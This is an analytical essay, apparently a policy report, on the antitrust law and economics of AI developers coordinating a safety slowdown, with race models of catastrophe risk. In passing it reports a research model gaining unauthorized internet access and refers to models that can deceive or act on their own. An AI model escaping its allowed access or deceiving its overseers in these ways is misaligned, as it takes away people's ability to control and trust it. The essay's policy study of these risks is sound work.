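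The Trump administration was hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond a waiver for conversations.

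*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a smaller measure in July, an antitrust exemption for developers that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

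On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination.

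Anthropic and OpenAI continued their price war four days later, so the talk of slowing down had not reduced their competition for customers. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained access to the internet. An outsider who saw only the pause could easily have mistaken it for the first step in an agreement.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had backed similar steps across the industry in an accord on superintelligence. The administration had therefore accepted part of the first step, but not the exemption.

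### A limit on how well models predict text

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

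Suppose a model reads three words and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. Multiplied together these make 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, so here it is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. For a text of N words, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that no developer may go below without new safeguards. Real models predict tokens, and developers divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to use the same test text and convert their results to a common unit.

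Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would give AI developers a common unit, as the barrel did for the oil companies. A common unit would make a joint limit easier to define and police, whether its purpose was good or bad. Perplexity scores could also show rivals how far ahead a developer's unreleased model was.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. A developer at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and train it to complete tasks instead, making it more capable without breaking the rule. Cartels have the same problem when members who are barred from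 cutting prices compete in other ways; the oil companies, for example, ended up restricting signs at petrol stations.

Kaplan's objection therefore applies to the limit both as a safety measure and as a tool for collusion. A fuller set of tests would do more for safety, but rivals would also learn more about one another from it unless an outsider kept the results.

### When is a joint pause illegal?

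American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Courts condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a textbook example of these per se violations, and a pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, regards this as a key barrier to cooperation on safety.

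The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams cooperate on some things. The Court still struck the limit down. AI developers would have trouble using the same argument, since each can make and sell its models without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that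 competition was too dangerous in its own market.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But the engineers also claimed to be protecting third parties, the people who would use the buildings, so the difference is mostly one of scale. Even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they have to consider what a lawsuit would cost. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide.

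How a pause is organized affects the risk of collusion. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The table gives Felstead's view of several versions of this scheme, along with a pause ordered by law.

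| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, possibly illegal per se | The terms that make it work also prove the agreement |
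| A statute orders developers to stop at defined thresholds | Very low | Congress is unlikely to pass one soon |

The auditor in the second version resembles the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. If each developer signs only because it knows the others are signing, a court could find an agreement among them, as the Supreme Court did with the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. Developers in the third version face a harsher dilemma, because the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make their pause credible would also be evidence against them in court.

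### Did the developers agree to anything?

*Buist* depends on whether several companies made a deal or only expressed the same opinion. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan quotes them as saying that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", which they say happened in Amodei's essay, the replies and Lehane's remark, respectively.

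Public statements could amount to an agreement, since the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* reached one without talking to each other. But the distributors acted on a specific request, whereas Amodei's essay left the limits on progress to later negotiation. Rivals can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing that any of them will, or by how much.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. Lehane's confirmation that the companies had been working together is the best such fact the *Buist* plaintiffs have. It would be strong evidence if the companies had discussed when to release models, but much weaker if they had compared ways of testing them. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed, even though models were getting better and cheaper that month.

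They also argue that Amodei's remark that developers would need a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one proves intent. If courts accepted this argument, a company would be safer never raising the legal question in public. Developers who slowed down by quietly watching one another would leave no such evidence and, if they had no agreement, would break no law.

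### Ways to make a pause lawful

The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Several contributors to the inquiry have brought up AI safety. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason, though courts would not have to follow them.

Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favorable letter would reassure companies about the department, but it could not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Ferguson's remarks suggest that the FTC would be skeptical.

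Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A 1984 law protects registered joint research ventures by guaranteeing them the rule of reason and limiting successful plaintiffs to their actual losses. The law would suit a shared laboratory for testing models much better than an agreement to stop building them. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to regulate them, as the *Buist* plaintiffs accept.

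A state government might be able to authorize coordination as well. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that federal antitrust law leaves states this power. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), when it upheld a California program that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to raise prices. Later cases require the state to clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the private companies that carry it out. The California program was lawful even though it worked against raisin buyers, so a state's approval can make a restriction lawful without making it good for the public. A state that is home to several leading developers may also have its own reasons to protect them.

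Congress could either mandate slowdowns or exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a model for exempting information sharing. It let companies exchange technical details of cyber threats, but stated that this did not permit them to fix prices, divide markets, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

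Most antitrust experts canvassed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that agree safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance, including prompt replies to requests for business review letters. One respondent recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

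The respondents disagreed about how much existing law can do. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' competence, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. At least one would accept a formal exemption. The Chamber neither counts the answers nor names the respondents, so the canvass is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

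### A remedy for a race, or protection for its leaders?

Supporters of a pacing agreement argue that no developer can leave the race on its own. Anthropic said in June that a developer that stops by itself changes little except who is in front. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause for six months, and none did. Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors wrote in a paper on cooperation in AI development that all developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same reasoning to this summer's debate. The strength of the temptation to defect depends on how much a lead is worth.

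Amodei adds that a pause would be more useful now than in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

Opponents see a joint slowdown as market leaders asking for permission to stop competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Amodei writes that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The oil companies also wanted to protect their commercial advantage when they froze their market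 shares. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on research largely because their rivals do, so a joint slowdown would let them all spend less and could make them more profitable, even if every one of them was sincere about safety.

Ferguson's suspicion has a basis in economics. The best open-weight models trail the American leaders by only about three months, so the leaders would lose most of their advantage if they paused for that long. They could profit from a long slowdown only if something held back the competitive fringe, such as a costly licensing system or a ban on Chinese models. An exemption combined with barriers to entry is therefore much more dangerous to competition than an exemption alone. By the same reasoning, developers who offered to slow down without asking for limits on their smaller rivals would be making a real sacrifice.

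The two sides agree on more than the lawsuit suggests. Karpf thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney in *Buist*, warns that AI could kill everyone if companies control its safety through private agreements. Both object to companies setting the limits themselves. But if the government won't set any, the only slowdown available for now may be a private one.

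### Terms that would make abuse harder

The developers could publish the whole agreement, including what triggers a pause, how they measure that trigger and what ends the pause. Customers and authorities could then see whether the agreement covered anything beyond dangerous capabilities. Publication alone is weak protection, because the companies would also be telling each other the terms, but it would make it harder for them to present a secret understanding about prices as part of the agreement.

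Someone has to inspect the training runs, and that person should not work for a rival. Chip orders and training schedules are the best evidence that a developer has slowed down, but they are also exactly what a cartel would want to know. An outside evaluator could examine them and tell the other developers only whether the company had kept within the limit. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to the government, while an evaluator chosen and paid by several developers might become the hub through which they collude. Evaluators who moved between rivals would need the same duty to keep launch dates and prices secret as a cloud company that serves them all.

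The developers should exchange no prices, customer lists or product plans, as under the 2015 cybersecurity law. Lawyers could sit in on their meetings and keep minutes for the antitrust authorities. The agreement should also leave each developer free to be safer than the standard requires and to advertise that it is. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on this freedom. He says that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies became much more interested in adopting it. If every developer promised to do no more than the common standard, that pressure would disappear, as it did among the carmakers.

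An expiry date would stop a temporary pause from becoming a permanent division of the market. But developers would be tempted to cheat near the end, as in any repeated game with a known last round, and could cheat earlier if they expected this from others. A legal penalty for cheating that still applied after the pause ended would prevent this, because developers would no longer depend on one another's retaliation. Without such a penalty, they could end the pause when an outside body found the danger under control, and set a later date on which it would lapse unless a public authority renewed it.

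## Do different missions and business models prevent coordination?

A pause or a truce on prices has to suit every developer that takes part, but the leading developers differ. Some sell AI to businesses, while others earn most of their money from advertising. A foundation oversees OpenAI, while founders control Meta and SpaceX. These differences make it harder to settle on what to hold back, and give some developers more reason than others to cheat. But rivals can sometimes win over the firm most tempted to cheat by leaving it more customers. The developers are also becoming more alike.

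### Why unequal rivals disagree

Suppose again that customers buy 100 − P units at price P. A monopolist with a unit cost of 10 would charge 55, and one with a unit cost of 30 would charge 65. Two colluding developers with those costs would want different prices even if neither ever cheated.

Firms with different costs may also want different kinds of deal. Hattori's *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* compares fixing a common price with sharing profits through side payments. Low-cost firms tend to prefer sharing profits, while high-cost firms tend to prefer fixing the price. Ivaldi and colleagues consider side payments implausible without an explicit agreement, so low-cost firms probably couldn't get the deal they prefer through tacit collusion.

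A developer with a big enough cost advantage can earn more from a price war than from sharing the market. Suppose customers will pay up to $10 for a coding task that costs one developer $2 and another $7. If they split the market equally at $10, the low-cost developer earns $8 on half the tasks, an average of $4 per task. In a price war it could win every task at just under $7 and earn almost $5 on each, so the threat of one wouldn't stop it from undercutting its rival. A developer is also hard to punish if it has spare computing power that its rivals lack.

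### How to keep an impatient firm colluding

Differences in patience are easier to deal with. Suppose two firms with equal costs together earn $100 million a year by colluding. One has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4. Either could defect and take the whole $100 million for one year, but would earn nothing afterwards.

| Impatient firm's share | Value of colluding to the patient firm | Value of colluding to the impatient firm | Result |
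|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | $83 million | The impatient firm defects |
| 60% | $400 million | $100 million | Both are willing to collude |
| 75% | $250 million | $125 million | Both are willing to collude |
| 95% | $50 million | $158 million | The patient firm defects |

If the two firms split the market equally, the impatient one cheats first. Giving it 60 to 90 percent of the market restores collusion. The patient firm still gains, because the alternative is a price war that leaves it with nothing.

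*Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) shows that collusion in such a market depends on the firms' average discount factor. For two firms, the average must be at least 0.5, and here it is 0.65. *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989) models how firms bargain over prices and shares, and finds that they split the market equally if both have discount factors above 0.5. A difference in patience therefore matters little when both firms are patient enough.

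The firms can gain even more by changing the shares over time. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) describes an arrangement in which impatient firms start with the largest share and gradually give it up to patient ones. If the impatient firm in the example took 80 percent in the first year and 60 percent from then on, collusion would be worth $120 million to it and $380 million to the other firm. Both figures are higher than if the impatient firm took 70 percent every year.

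Without talking, AI developers would probably struggle to arrange for the less patient firm to get a larger share of the market. The more patient firm would have to lose customers on purpose, and its rival might conclude that it had won them with a better model. Each firm would also want to seem impatient to get the larger share.

Two developers can also fail to agree on how to split the market when one has low costs and the other is impatient. Suppose the patient developer can do the $10 task for $2, while the impatient one needs $7. The patient developer now wants at least 66 percent of the market, because it would do well in a price war. The impatient developer still needs 60 percent, so no division satisfies both unless the cost gap shrinks from $5 to about $2.67.

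### How the developers differ

A discount factor of 0.4 corresponds to a yearly interest rate of 150 percent. Although no leading developer pays that much, a company that pays 25 percent for capital and has a 50 percent chance of failing within a year has the same discount factor. A developer's patience therefore depends heavily on whether it could run out of money.

| Developer | Control | Main sources of revenue | Computing power | Need for outside capital |
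|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Subscriptions and sales to businesses | Mostly rented | High |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Sales to businesses, including through an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Mostly rented | High over the long run, but it has large reserves |
| Google | The founders hold about half the votes | Advertising and cloud services | Mostly its own, including its own chips | Low |
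| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Advertising | Mostly its own | Lower than at OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Rockets, satellite internet, computing leases and AI products | Its own, some of it leased to rivals | High |

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarized by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and capital spending of $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes's *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI spending from advertising profits, so they could outlast the others in a price war.

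Anthropic is somewhere in between. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, while a profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

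Those commitments could strengthen Anthropic's reasons to cut prices. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than power under its long contracts. A developer gains less by undercutting rivals while it has to serve extra customers with expensive capacity. Once the cheaper capacity arrives, Anthropic will have to pay for much of it whether or not anyone uses it, so each new customer will cost little to serve.

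The companies' sources of revenue also affect what they would want to hold back. A company that sells tokens gains directly from a higher price per token. Meta may prefer AI to be cheap or free, because it earns more when people spend longer on its services. SpaceX's sources of AI revenue include computing leases, its Grok models and Cursor, a coding company it acquired (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). High AI prices might help Grok but reduce rivals' need for SpaceX's computers.

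Whoever controls a firm decides how long it will wait for profit. Investors cannot easily replace Zuckerberg or Musk after a bad quarter. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its independent trust. Leaders this secure can give up profit today to maintain a truce or fight a long price war.

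*OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove directors and that its safety committee can halt releases. The foundation also has a financial reason to plan for the long term. It held about 26 percent of the company in October 2025 and will receive more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Other shareholders have no such condition, but they now have more to gain from success because the restructuring removed a cap on their profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that OpenAI had limited investors' profits to 100 times the value of their original stake and promised the rest to the nonprofit.

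### What a mission does to the incentive to defect

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI has the same legal form. Directors of both companies therefore have more legal room to pass up profit, but they must still judge whether humanity would benefit more if they slowed down or stayed ahead.

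Economists have studied collusion between a private firm and a public one that cares about consumers as well as profit. In *Welfare-Improving Mixed Collusion*, Mota, Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2020) find that if the public firm cares only mildly about consumers, both firms cut output, much as two private firms would, so a mission has to be strong to change the outcome. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because a public firm that wants low prices is pulled toward producing more, while a developer worried about safety may want to produce less.

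Whether a safety mission favors restraint depends on what the developer thinks of its rivals. Suppose it believes that its own powerful new model would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a rival's would carry a 20 percent risk. If it races, it finishes first and the risk is 5 percent. If it holds back and the rival secretly goes ahead, the risk is 20 percent. Leaving profit aside, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of the rival cheating is below one in four. If it considered its own model just as dangerous as the rival's, holding back would reduce the risk unless the rival was certain to cheat.

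So fear of the technology encourages developers to cooperate, but they are less likely to do so when each believes it is the safer one. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic (Torres, 2026, *OpenAI Files for IPO, One Week After Rival Anthropic*), which suggests some of that confidence. The US government has reasoned similarly about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because the Chinese would not.

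There is good evidence that people at several developers share the fear. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who doubted that any developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote of his employer and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

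This shared fear could give developers a plan that everyone recognizes, which the larger groups in Fonseca's experiments lacked until they could talk. The fear would help developers agree to slow down, but it gives them no reason to raise prices. It also has not led any of them to hold back alone for long. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself.

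Outsiders have reason to doubt some of the warnings. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Anthropic suggested a conditional slowdown only days after filing to go public, and critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). If rivals also suspect that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, they will trust its restraint less.

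### Do feuds between founders matter?

Musk helped found OpenAI and has sued it over its turn toward profit. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's closest competitor. Axios described "new bad blood" in the industry this summer and found Anthropic more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even where the two companies' views and business interests were similar.

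Hostility makes it harder to start a truce, because a founder who distrusts a rival is more likely to mistake an innocent move for cheating. Once a truce exists, though, a grudge may help sustain it. A founder who enjoys hurting a rival is more likely to carry out a threatened price war, whereas a purely calculating one might let a small defection pass to avoid the cost.

Some rivals already do business despite their hostility. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029, according to The State of AI. Three months of payments at that rate would equal about half the revenue of SpaceX's AI business from July to September. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call for pacing the same day it appeared. The heads of Shell and Exxon had been fighting a worldwide price war shortly before they met at Achnacarry, so the AI founders' feuds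 are only weak evidence that they could never cooperate.

### What is making the developers more alike

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June but had not decided when to list and saw advantages in staying private.

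A listing makes it easier to raise money, so a company that might otherwise have run short can be more patient. That would bring the independent developers closer to Google and Meta in how long they can wait for profits. But a listing can also shorten managers' horizons. Obara and Zincenko give both the cost of capital and managers' own time preferences as reasons firms discount the future differently. Executives who hope to sell shares soon may cut prices to report faster growth, or stop cutting them to report a profit. Founder control weakens this pressure at Anthropic and SpaceX but does not remove it, since both may want to sell more shares later.

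Public accounts also show rivals how a company is doing. Anthropic disclosed that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. OpenAI could not have learned this from Anthropic's price list. A rival could not use the figure to detect a small secret price cut, because it is too broad to identify any one contract and Anthropic published it a month after the quarter ended, but it would still help the rival notice a large cut.

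Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that investors would compare Anthropic and OpenAI once both had published their accounts, and warned that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public benefit duty. That would give Anthropic's managers a reason to run it more like an ordinary company. Index funds will also come to own shares in several developers. Such a fund gains little when one developer takes customers from another, but it has few ways to make founder-controlled companies compete less.

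Employees who change companies have some idea of how their former colleagues think, which can help their new employer interpret a rival's moves. They may also spread the same worries about safety from one company to another. But a departing researcher may know a method that would help the new employer get ahead.

The products are also converging. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, up from $1 billion three months earlier, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. OpenAI sells a competing agent, Codex, and SpaceX entered the market by buying Cursor. Companies that sell similar agents to the same businesses can compare prices more easily and would find it easier to settle on a common price. But they can also win more customers from each other, and so far they have responded by cutting prices.

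## Would the chance of a decisive lead make a firm or state defect?

Developers that sell similar products can punish a rival by winning back customers from it, but only while they can still compete with it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals permanently and would therefore have no punishment to fear. So a firm or state tempted to race for such a lead has to weigh the benefits of gaining it mainly against the consequences of trying and failing.

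### How large would the prize have to be?

Suppose an actor earns 1 unit a year for as long as it and its rivals hold back. At 10 percent interest, that income is worth 10 units today. If the actor races, it has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth W. If it fails, its rivals retaliate and leave it with 5 units. Racing is then worth 0.1W + 0.9 × 5, which exceeds 10 when W is above 55.

Two equal actors earn 2 a year between them, so taking over everything they now share would be worth only 20. Neither would race for that at these odds. They would race only if the prize included something neither has today, such as control of a much larger future economy or lasting safety from foreign enemies.

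A higher chance of success lowers the threshold, and so does secrecy. If rivals never notice a failed attempt, they don't retaliate, and the actor goes back to earning 1 a year. The actor loses nothing by failing, so any prize above 10 makes the attempt worthwhile. In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability p and failure leaves the actor with F on average, the threshold is (10 − (1 − p)F)/p.

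| Chance of success | Threshold if rivals always notice a failure | If they notice half the time | If they never notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105 | 57.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 55 | 32.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |

Secrecy can also raise a defector's chance of success, because rivals who find out late respond late. If secrecy doubled that chance to 20 percent and hid half of all failures, the threshold would fall from 55 to 20.

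Fear of the other side has a similar effect. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a rival will break out first and leave the actor with nothing, holding back is worth 6.3 instead of 10, and the threshold for racing falls from 55 to about 18. Two actors who would both rather hold back can therefore push each other into a race just by suspecting each other.

A company usually has less to win than a state. Its own government can tax it, break it up or seize its models, so beating every other developer would not make it dominant unless it could also defy that government. No higher authority has such power over the United States or China. The calculation also assumes that a prize twice as large is twice as good, which is doubtful for anyone already rich and secure.

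### What race models say about rivals' knowledge

An actor in a hurry may also take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

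A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases lowering safety adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

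Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No skill known | Each team knows its own | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

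Knowledge of rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a leader that knows the runner-up is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it can keep a safety level of at most 0.3, because above that the runner-up could overtake it by giving up on safety. A leader that is further ahead can be more careful.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, transparency can lead teams to take more risk, whereas in the theory of collusion it helps rivals hold back. The apparent conflict arises because the teams in the model race only once, so they can't reward restraint or punish a defection. They can use what they know about a rival's progress only to decide how much risk to take. In a repeated game, rivals need to know whether someone has sped up, not how close they are to one another.

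Later work qualifies the result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing capabilities can reduce the danger as well as increase it, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. It also finds that, under most assumptions, a race is no safer when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) distinguishes races that could end soon from those with a long way to go, because the timing affects how much a developer gains by skipping precautions. In that model, the risk falls only on the developer that takes it, which fits a failed product better than a global catastrophe.

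### Racing when rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI can. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose that each year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 15 percent, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 5 percent a year. If both slow to the speed of safety research, they give up half of that growth. With a constant risk of disaster whenever AI is ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities:

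- **Below 2.5 percent a year**, the risk costs the firms less than the growth they would give up, so they cannot sustain a slowdown.
- **Between 2.5 and 10 percent**, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Above 10 percent**, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival didn't, so endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

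In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms at a safe speed, provided each would notice in time if the other sped up. In this example, with interest at 10 percent and a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster, each firm would have to notice within about 4.7 years. If the risk is 3 percent, each would have to notice within 11 months.

In this model, neither firm can win outright, because a firm that gets ahead earns more but its rival stays in business and can keep racing. If a secret head start could bring a decisive advantage, the firms would have to detect it sooner than these figures suggest. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

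### Would a lead grow or disappear?

Leads in AI have been short so far, but AI that speeds up AI research could change this. If a leader that is six months ahead doubles its pace and the follower does not, the lead grows every year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the follower reaches the leader's current position in three months instead of six.

The best public evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with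 a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

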